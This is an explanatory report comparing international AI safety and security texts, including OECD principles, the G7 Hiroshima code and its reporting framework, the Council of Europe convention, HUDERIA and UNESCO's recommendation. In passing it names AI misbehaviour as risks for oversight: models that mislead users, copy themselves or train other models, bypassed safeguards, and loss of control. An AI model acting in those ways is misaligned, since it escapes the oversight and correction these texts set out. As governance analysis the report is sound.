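# International recommendations on AI safety and security compared

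## Who makes the recommendations and what force they have

International recommendations on AI safety and security are texts in which governments, companies or experts from several countries set out how developers should build advanced AI and how states should supervise it. The first that a large group of governments adopted was the May 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. More than a dozen have followed, three of them within nine weeks in the autumn of 2026. Political attention has also grown. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 leaders raised concerns over AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*,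 2026).

Almost none of these texts are legally binding, but they differ a good deal in who agreed to them, how the agreement came about, and what a government or company loses by ignoring them.

### The basic terms

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's failures, its misuse, or loss of control, where people can no longer steer, constrain or stop the system. Safety problems therefore include both a model that misreads a scan and one that helps a customer make a nerve agent.

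AI security is a harder term because it has two meanings, which are easily confused. The older one is the protection of AI systems from attackers. Developers most need to guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model. The newer meaning is the protection of states and the public from attacks made with AI. In September 2026, a group of national leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that the rapid development of such models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". A security engineer at an AI company could read that as a warning about stolen weights. The leaders evidently had the second meaning in mind, with the model as the source of the danger, because their next sentence concerns AI systems that have broken into other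 people's computers.

The Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, opens with the first meaning, as its signatories want AI that is itself "safe, secure, useful". But when President Emmanuel Macron of France announced it, he wrote of real risks to "notre sécurité collective", our collective security, in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces. The French word *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". Canada's government published the declaration online as Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and its French version uses only *sécurité*. The ambiguity matters in practice because a government that asks for a "security" test may want to know whether thieves can reach the model's weights or whether the model can break into a bank, and a laboratory would test for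 these in quite different ways.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can leave this class within a year even if no one changes it. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that requires extra safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might set one at the point where a model could guide someone with no laboratory training through making a pathogen. Some laws instead use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is easier to measure but a weaker indicator of danger.

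### How a text comes about

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or club whose members are states. The UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe are organisations with charters and permanent staff. The G7 is a club with neither. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) lists its members as France, the United States, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The OECD's 2019 recommendation is typical of what the chartered organisations produce. Delegates negotiate a draft in committee until no member objects, and the council of all members then adopts it. Any member can block the draft, so the wording tends to end up close to what the most reluctant government will accept, but no member can later dismiss the result as somebody else's text.

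Some international bodies choose not to make recommendations. The co-chairs of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left policy recommendations out of its first report, presented in July 2026, because they feared politicising its evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

At summits of willing governments, the host circulates a text and invites signatures, and governments that dislike the text don't sign. For example, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 had participants from over 100 countries, according to the opening paragraph of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but only 58 countries signed the statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) names the United States and the United Kingdom among those that did not.

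Leaders can also collect signatures without holding a summit. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By 20 November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission as signatories.

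A call that collects signatures can be worded more boldly than one that requires consensus, because its drafters do not have to persuade those who disagree. But those who do not sign may be the ones who matter most. The UN panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, puts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15% in China. A call that neither government has signed lacks the support of the two states with the most direct power over frontier developers.

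Non-governmental forums are groups of scientists, companies or civil society organisations that issue recommendations without state authority. A small group wrote the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, where a red line is a use or behaviour of AI that should be prohibited whatever its benefits. Experts then signed the text in their own names, so a founder's signature commits only the founder, not the company. The call's *Individual Signatories* list includes Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, and Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

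The Paris Call mixes these forms, since states, companies and civil society groups all signed it. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), leaders of eight countries besides France took part in the meeting on 9 November, along with the US Treasury secretary. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six states that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone thus took part without signing on the day. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. The Call remains open for signature, so any count of signatories needs a date. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI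 leaders, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

### What happens when someone ignores it

The title of a text is a poor guide to its legal force. The French presidency published the November text as a "call", in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian government titled it a "joint declaration", and the Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is labelled a "diplomatic statement". All three versions have the same wording, and none has legal effect. Legal force depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves in law. Agreed texts that set expectations without binding the parties are called soft law.

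Treaties have the most force, though they affect companies only through the national laws that implement them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is the only treaty among the main safety texts. It binds the states that ratify it, and a state that then ignores it breaks international law. Such breaches seldom reach a court, but other parties can protest and a monitoring body can publish criticism. The effect of this criticism depends on small procedural rules. Under the OECD's older Anti-Bribery Convention, members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto its own report. A commentary in IPS Journal proposes that convention's technical body as a model for an international AI institution.

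A formal recommendation is a text that an organisation adopts under its own charter. Members must consider it but need not follow it. The constitution of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, requires each member to put a recommendation before its competent authorities within a year. A government that does so and then takes no further action has broken no rule, but it can expect a poor entry in the next progress report and awkward questions from other members.

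A declaration has weaker enforcement, usually with no reporting duty and no body to question signatories. Hindustan Times noted that the Call for Control is not a binding regulation and creates no UN agency. A signatory that does nothing risks embarrassment only if someone is keeping track. The greater danger may be that one large country withdraws and the others lose their reason to continue. The IPS Journal commentary gives the example of the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax, which it says unravelled once President Donald Trump withdrew the United States.

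The Bridgetown call of 23 November 2026 has less force than a declaration with signatories, because governments made no commitments in it. The UN had not planned a negotiated outcome for the summit in Barbados, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing text as a political appeal by the two hosts, with no firm funding and no settled list of supporters.

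Company commitments are public promises by developers. In the AI Action Summit statement, governments at the 2025 Paris summit called those made at the earlier summits "voluntary commitments". A company that drops such a promise faces bad press and, in some countries, action by a consumer regulator if the promise misled customers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime in the Élysée's communiqué on the Paris Call, and the French safety group CeSIA complained, in Stanciuc's report, that the text lacks means of enforcement. Macron seems to have recognized this gap, and in his message to Bridgetown he argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition for access to markets. If a government wrote that into law, a developer that refused to sign would lose customers, so signing would no longer be voluntary in practice.

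Technical standards already work somewhat like this. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, so certification covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a given product performs. Following it is voluntary, but a firm without the certificate may lose a contract with a buyer who requires one. Where a law treats compliance with a standard as evidence of legal compliance, a firm that doesn't follow that standard must prove legal compliance some other way. A little-known standard can therefore cost a company more than a declaration signed by many national leaders.

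An open letter has no force beyond the reputation of its signatories. The people it addresses need not even reply.

### The main instruments

The numbers in the table are those at launch unless a later date stands beside them.

| Date | Text | Body or host | Who joined | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Recommendation on AI | OECD | 42 countries, more since | Governments and companies | Formal recommendation |
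| Nov 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | 193 member states | Mainly governments | Formal recommendation |
| Oct 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | G7 members and the EU | Companies | Voluntary code |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK summit | 28 countries and the EU | Mainly governments | Declaration |
| Dec 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Technical standard |
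| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul summit | 16 companies | Companies | Company commitment |
| Sept 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | First signatories included the EU, UK and US | Governments | Treaty, binding once ratified and in force |
| Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | UN member states | Mainly governments | Declaration |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | France and India | 58 countries | Mainly governments | Declaration |
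| Sept 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Civil society groups | Over 200 individuals | Governments | Open letter |
| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | United States | 35 countries | Governments | Declaration |
| July 2026 | Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 countries | Governments | Agreement to found an organisation |
| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 22 leaders; 32 states and the European Commission by 20 Nov | Companies and governments | Declaration |
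| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | France | 6 states; 18 leaders of states and 11 of AI companies by 23 Nov | Companies and governments | Declaration with company commitments |
| Nov 2026 | Bridgetown call | UN and Barbados | The hosts; other support open | Governments | Hosts' appeal |

### Chronology, 2019 to November 2026

The dates of the first three AI summits come from CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and the dates of the summer 2026 meetings come from Tanner and colleagues.

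- 2019: OECD Recommendation on AI (May).
- 2021: UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November).
- 2023: G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct (October); AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (1–2 November); ISO/IEC 42001 (December).
- 2024: AI Seoul Summit (21–22 May); opening of the Council of Europe convention for signature and adoption of the Global Digital Compact (September).
- 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris (10–11 February); UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (August); Global Call for AI Red Lines (September); launch of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative (December).
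- 2026, to July: AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (February); G7 summit at Évian (15–17 June); second Pax Silica summit in Washington (25–26 June); first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (6–7 July); World AI Conference in Shanghai (17–20 July).
- 2026, from September: Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September); UN Security Council meeting on AI (September); Paris Call (9 November); Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety (23 November).

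## The OECD and G7 case for voluntary principles and public reporting

In 2019, OECD governments agreed on short principles for anyone who makes or runs an AI system. In 2023, the G7 expanded those principles into eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they carry out the actions. The principles, actions and reporting are all voluntary. The OECD and G7 hope that companies will behave better, and governments will write more compatible laws, once everyone uses the same terms and companies answer the same questions in public.

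### The OECD principles

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare what became the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ministers adopted it in May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. The Recommendation's five principles are for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from the team that designs it to a hospital that operates it.

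1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Actors should aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as lower inequality.
2. **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** Actors should keep people able to oversee systems and, since the 2024 revision, should also address misuse, whether anyone intended it or not.
3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone whom an output harms should get enough information to challenge it.
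4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly and safely throughout their lives.
5. **Accountability.** Actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records of datasets and decisions, and manage risk at every phase.

The robustness principle is the most directly relevant to AI safety. Systems should pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. A company that sells a chemistry assistant therefore can't answer a complaint about poison recipes by pointing to terms of use that forbid them, since that misuse was easy to foresee.

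In May 2024 ministers added a clause to the OECD principles calling for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely retire AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. An operator overrides a system by cancelling its decision but leaving it running, as when a pharmacist blocks a dose that software proposes. A developer repairs a system by changing it, for example by retraining a model that has started to mislead its users. Retiring a system means taking it out of service, which may need planning to do safely if a hospital depends on it.

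This is a modest provision against loss of control, though undesired behaviour is enough to trigger it even if nobody has been harmed. Ministers did not say who should be able to use the mechanism, how often it should be tested, or how the clause applies to models whose weights the developer has published. A developer can no longer retire a model once thousands of people hold copies, and "as appropriate" leaves open whether that is a reason not to publish the weights or whether such models fall outside the clause.

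The five recommendations to governments are mostly about helping AI along. Governments should:

- invest in research and open datasets;
- foster shared infrastructure for data and computing;
- give firms controlled environments in which to try out systems, and adapt regulation so that it encourages innovation and competition;
- train people and support workers whom AI displaces;
- cooperate across borders, including on technical standards and on indicators that allow comparison.

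None of these asks a government to license a powerful model, test it or stop its release.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The OECD principles apply equally to spam filters and frontier models. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to produce two narrower documents, a set of eleven guiding principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the principles as the code's companion. The code is for developers of the most advanced foundation models and generative systems, but the G7 set no threshold of computing power or capability to define which models qualify.

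**Before release**, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks (action 1). The G7 calls for both internal and independent external testing, in secure environments and at several checkpoints, with records that show how the developer reached its decisions. It lists seven kinds of risk to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy violations, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The G7 notes that hacking abilities can also help defenders and may belong in a product, so a model does not automatically fail testing because it has them. Developers should also manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and copyright (action 11).

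After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and address them (action 2). The G7 suggests bounties or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses. Developers should then share such information, including information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, with other companies, governments and researchers (action 4). The G7 set no deadline for these reports and did not define "incident".

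**Security** in the code means protecting the AI system itself (action 6). Developers should keep model weights in a secure environment that few people can access, to reduce the risk of theft and unsanctioned release. They should also run a programme to detect threats from their own staff that is as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

Three more actions concern **disclosure**. Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the system's limitations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers (action 3). They should disclose their risk management policies (action 5). Where the technology allows, they should mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, so that users can recognise it (action 7). The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

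The remaining actions concern research and wider cooperation. Developers should prioritize research on safety and security (action 8), systems that help with problems such as climate change and global health (action 9), and the development of international technical standards (action 10). The G7 did not set a minimum budget for any of these actions.

The code also sets something close to a red line by saying that developers should not build or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable" but does not specify a test result that would show a developer had reached that line. It also presents the code as an interim measure, for use "while governments develop more enduring" rules.

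### How a company reports

The G7 promised in the code to work on monitoring tools. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), it called on the OECD to develop them in 2024, under Italy's presidency. The OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the framework. Most were companies that could later file reports, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The safety organisation SaferAI was one of the few exceptions.

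A report goes through these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** The organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot file.
2. **Answers.** Staff fill in an online questionnaire, which takes three to four hours by the estimate in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They must answer every question and leave out confidential material.
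3. **Attestation.** The organisation declares that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. **Publication.** The OECD posts the report in full, under the organisation's name.
5. **Renewal.** The organisation files again at least every twelve months. Between reports, the OECD may ask for additional submissions.

Brookings counts 39 questions in seven sections. The table shows how the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, divides them, with a paraphrased example of what each section covers.

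| Section | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Which evaluation results do you publish? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you report incidents publicly? |
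| Content authentication | 2 | Can users identify content that your system generated? |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research do you support on safety and security? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital literacy programmes? |

The OECD's staff check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A developer could write that it never tests in secure environments and still get its report published. It could also falsely claim to have a programme against insider threats, and these checks would not catch it.

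The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if the organisation supplies false information or acts against its own report. OECD staff do not look for such cases, so the evidence will usually have to come from outsiders such as journalists or former employees. The ban on confidential material makes that evidence harder for them to find, particularly on security, where companies have good reason to keep details secret. The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not mean it endorses the organisation's practices or certifies that the organisation follows the code.

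The first round produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which separates model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris public transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. This wider membership makes sense if the aim is to spread good habits through the economy, but it is less useful for comparing frontier developers, because a school's report has little bearing on how well those developers protect their model weights.

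### Due diligence

The OECD has also told companies how to organise the work behind such answers. It released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from AusNCP, Australia's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on business conduct. Due diligence here means continually finding and dealing with harm that a company might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business partners.

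The OECD addresses the guidance to three groups of companies: suppliers of inputs such as data, chips, cloud computing and capital; companies that develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use AI in their own business. A bank that finances a developer is therefore within its scope, which is broader than that of the Hiroshima code. All of them should follow six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
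2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what they have done.
6. Provide or cooperate in a remedy where appropriate.

The OECD uses the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers to show how responsibility can pass along the chain. If the company sells the software without adequate safeguards to an employer with a record of unlawful union-busting, and the employer uses it to sack organisers, the seller has contributed to the harm. If a university obtains the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect that use.

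Companies that cannot tackle every risk at once should rank them by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A company that faces a risk of rare catastrophe and a risk of frequent minor harm should monitor both but respond first to whichever it considers more significant at the time. It also sets its own thresholds for how much risk to tolerate. This may work well enough for biased hiring software, but for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, it lets a private company decide how much risk the public should bear.

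The civil society network OECD Watch regrets in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI", though it finds the guidance useful. The OECD says it avoided a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not become outdated. The guidance gives examples of high-risk uses, including CBRN weapons, critical infrastructure and mental health advice to minors, but companies set their own priorities.

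The guidance has one advantage over the Hiroshima code. It builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, so anyone who thinks a company has breached those guidelines can complain to a government-backed National Contact Point where the company operates or is based. The contact point offers mediation and must issue a final statement when it closes the case. It cannot impose fines, but a company that ignores the guidelines may have to explain itself to the people it harmed.

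### What the G7 leaders agreed at Évian

G7 ministers still supported the Hiroshima process in late May 2026. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that they welcomed the revised reporting framework and said France would start discussions on AI with the OECD and an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The nine declarations that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues.

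The leaders' clearest agreement on AI was about children. They called for products with safety built in from the design stage, chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also favoured compatible rules across advanced economies over separate national ones, applying the OECD's usual argument to a narrower subject. Summit guests included executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce, and leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with technology companies over a working lunch. The talks also covered supply chains and sharing information about incidents, but Tanner and colleagues record no commitments on either.

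The silence on the Hiroshima AI Process may only mean that ministers now handle it as routine business. It is still a poor sign for a voluntary scheme, because companies deciding whether to spend time on a report will notice whether heads of government seem to care.

### The case for voluntary texts

Supporters of this approach expect countries to keep regulating AI differently. Governments that share definitions can understand one another's rules while keeping their own courts, regulators and statutes. In the OECD's announcement of the 2024 revision, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called the principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking". The G7 code explicitly allows each jurisdiction to implement the code's actions in its own way. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the wider Hiroshima framework as a promising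 sign that countries are converging on responsible development.

At each step, the due diligence guidance points companies to related provisions in other frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, the US risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The OECD cautions that these provisions are not equivalent, but a firm that sells in both South Korea and the EU can still see where one set of records might work for both, and may avoid rebuilding a product for each market.

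Voluntary principles can also be adopted and revised quickly. Ministers adopted the 2019 principles eight months after the expert group first met. When the definition of an AI system needed updating, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI, an OECD committee approved a new draft on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it just over three weeks later, on 8 November. Few parliaments could amend a statute that quickly. Monitoring was slower, as the reporting framework arrived more than a year after the code.

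The argument for disclosure is that companies can learn from each other's answers and outsiders can compare them. In the OECD (2026) press release on version 2.0, Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki said that sharing practices would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. Customers can also ask about a published answer, and critics can try to disprove it. This works best when the companies that people worry about take part, but developers with poor practices have the least reason to volunteer.

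The principles are the top layer of the guidance, and the layers below are more specific. On their own, the principles are open to the objection that they permit almost anything, since hardly any developer would admit to taking "unreasonable" risks and phrases such as "as appropriate" give a reluctant company plenty of room. On security, the OECD principles say only that systems should be secure, while the Hiroshima code says developers should limit access to model weights and establish a programme to detect insider threats. The questionnaire then includes a question on whether the company has such a programme. A company without one must admit it in public, lie, or decline to file, and outsiders learn more from any of these than from a promise to be secure.

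This approach works well for establishing whether a company has a certain practice, but much less well for deciding how safe is safe enough. None of the layers contains a capability threshold at which a developer must stop, and the due diligence guidance lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Two developers could follow all of the recommendations conscientiously, find the same dangerous ability in their models and make opposite decisions about release. A government that wants both to make the same decision would have to set the limit itself.

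## The Council of Europe and UNESCO case for human rights and law

While the OECD and G7 ask developers to describe how they manage risk, the Council of Europe and UNESCO start with the people AI affects. They ask governments to ensure that AI does not violate people's existing rights, and that anyone whose rights it violates can complain and get redress. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has put this into a treaty. UNESCO has put it into a recommendation, which many more states support but which has less legal force.

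### Who the Framework Convention binds

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The report indicates what the drafters intended, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

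The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026. Fifteen of the 20 states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name.

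Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it can take effect. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention then comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more signatories, three of them members, ratified by 15 December 2026, it would come into force on 1 April 2027.

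Each party will have to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors that work on their behalf. A company that scores benefit claims under contract to a ministry therefore falls under the same rules as the ministry.

The duty is looser for all other companies. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' AI in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to the companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", which the Council of Europe's explanatory report says may include voluntary ones. Overheid.nl lists three declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention to companies, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories need not declare their choice until they ratify, and any party can change its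 declaration later.

A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its **national security** interests, whoever carries them out, so the exemption can cover an intelligence agency's private contractor. Such activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention excludes national defence altogether, as does the Council of Europe's statute. Under the explanatory report's narrow reading of the national security exemption, the convention still applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and to the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. But the government concerned will usually be the first to judge what its security requires, and the people affected may never learn that it used AI.

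### What governments must do

The convention has seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and a government can meet many of its duties with laws it already has.

Reliability is the principle closest to AI safety. Parties must take measures "as appropriate" to promote it, which could include quality and security requirements. The explanatory report adds that developers and operators should treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life. The reliability principle is about as general as the OECD's robustness principle.

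The duties on **risk and impact management** are more specific. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and likely the harm is. They must continue throughout the system's life, include monitoring and leave a written record. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. The explanatory report suggests that testing may include access for independent auditors.

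Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they find incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention itself bans no uses, so one party could prohibit face recognition in public squares, another could allow it with a warrant, and both could comply.

The duties on **remedies** address the problem that people often do not know an AI system contributed to a decision about them. For systems that can significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that someone documents the relevant information and gives it to the authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. They must also have an effective way to complain to the authorities. Each government decides what counts as "significantly" and "substantially",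 so an agency might argue that its software only advised a caseworker, who made the decision independently.

When a system significantly affects people's rights, they must also have effective procedural safeguards. The explanatory report gives human review as an example and says that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. Such limits come close to a measure against loss of control, which is unusual in a treaty written largely with public administration in mind.

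Each party must set up or designate an independent national body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the convention has no court of its own and no fines. Any party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

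### How HUDERIA works

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is for both public bodies and companies. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, as the Council of Europe recounts in its guide to the method. The organisation's AI committee adopted the methodology in November 2024. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* divides it into four steps:

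1. **Context-based risk analysis.** Staff collect facts about the system, its purpose and its setting, and judge whether it could pose a significant risk. In an earlier draft, the Council of Europe explained that the result also determines how thorough the later steps need to be.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** They consult people whom the system may affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** They examine the possible harms in detail and rank them.
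4. **Mitigation plan.** They decide how to prevent or reduce the harms.

They then repeat the assessment as the technology and its surroundings change. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page lists four factors in the assessment: scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Scale is how seriously the harm affects each person, and scope is how many people it affects. Together with reversibility, they determine how severe a harm is. Probability is separate, since a severe harm may be very unlikely.

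Suppose a city pays benefits to 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are cheating. It buys a fraud detector that flags 800 of the cheats and 1,980 (2%) of the 99,000 honest claimants. About 71% of the people it flags are innocent, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 2%.

The table compares two ways of using the detector. In the second, caseworkers look at every flag before the city stops any payment, and they correct nine out of ten false alarms.

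| Factor | Payments stop at once | A caseworker checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Honest people lose money for rent and food | Most face only questions and a delay |
| Scope | 1,980 honest people lose payments | About 200 honest people lose payments |
| Probability of a wrongful stop | 2% for each honest claimant | 0.2% for each honest claimant |
| Reversibility | The city can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction | The same for those who lose payments, but far fewer do |

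The first design is hard to defend, because it does grave and partly permanent harm to many people who did nothing wrong. The second might be acceptable, depending on who the remaining 200 are. Claimants might point out during the consultation that the detector treats irregular wages as suspicious, so most of its errors affect shift workers and cleaners. The city would then have a discrimination problem that the 0.2% average does not show. It would also have a rule-of-law problem if nobody could explain to a judge why the detector had flagged someone.

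HUDERIA leaves the final judgement to its users. The Council of Europe describes it as non-binding guidance that is not meant as an aid to interpreting the convention. The city could carry out every step, conclude that the first design is intolerable and still adopt it, unless the convention or national law prevented it.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

All 193 of UNESCO's member states at the time adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They included China but not the United States, which had left UNESCO and did not rejoin until 2023. The Recommendation is much broader than the convention, with chapters on subjects such as education, culture, gender and the environment.

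UNESCO's principle on safety and security uses "security" in its older sense. UNESCO asks those responsible for a system to prevent and eliminate both safety and security risks throughout the system's life, and links this to good training data and privacy protection. The principle, which came a year before ChatGPT, sets no capability threshold.

The **proportionality test** is more useful because it applies before anyone has decided to use AI. Whoever chooses an AI method should be able to show that it suits a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary, does not violate human rights, fits the context and has a sound scientific basis. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim for the city with the benefits detector. But if random checks and a comparison with tax records would catch nearly as much fraud, the detector fails the test, however carefully the city plans to use it. HUDERIA's scores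 for severity and probability could easily fail to reflect this, because they describe the harm a system does, not whether it is needed.

Unlike the convention, UNESCO also rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which an authority rates people's general conduct and rewards or punishes them for it. It says people should generally not hand life-and-death decisions to AI, and a human should have the final say where a decision is hard to reverse. Even governments that extensively monitor their own citizens agreed to this, perhaps because a UNESCO recommendation does not let those citizens take them to court.

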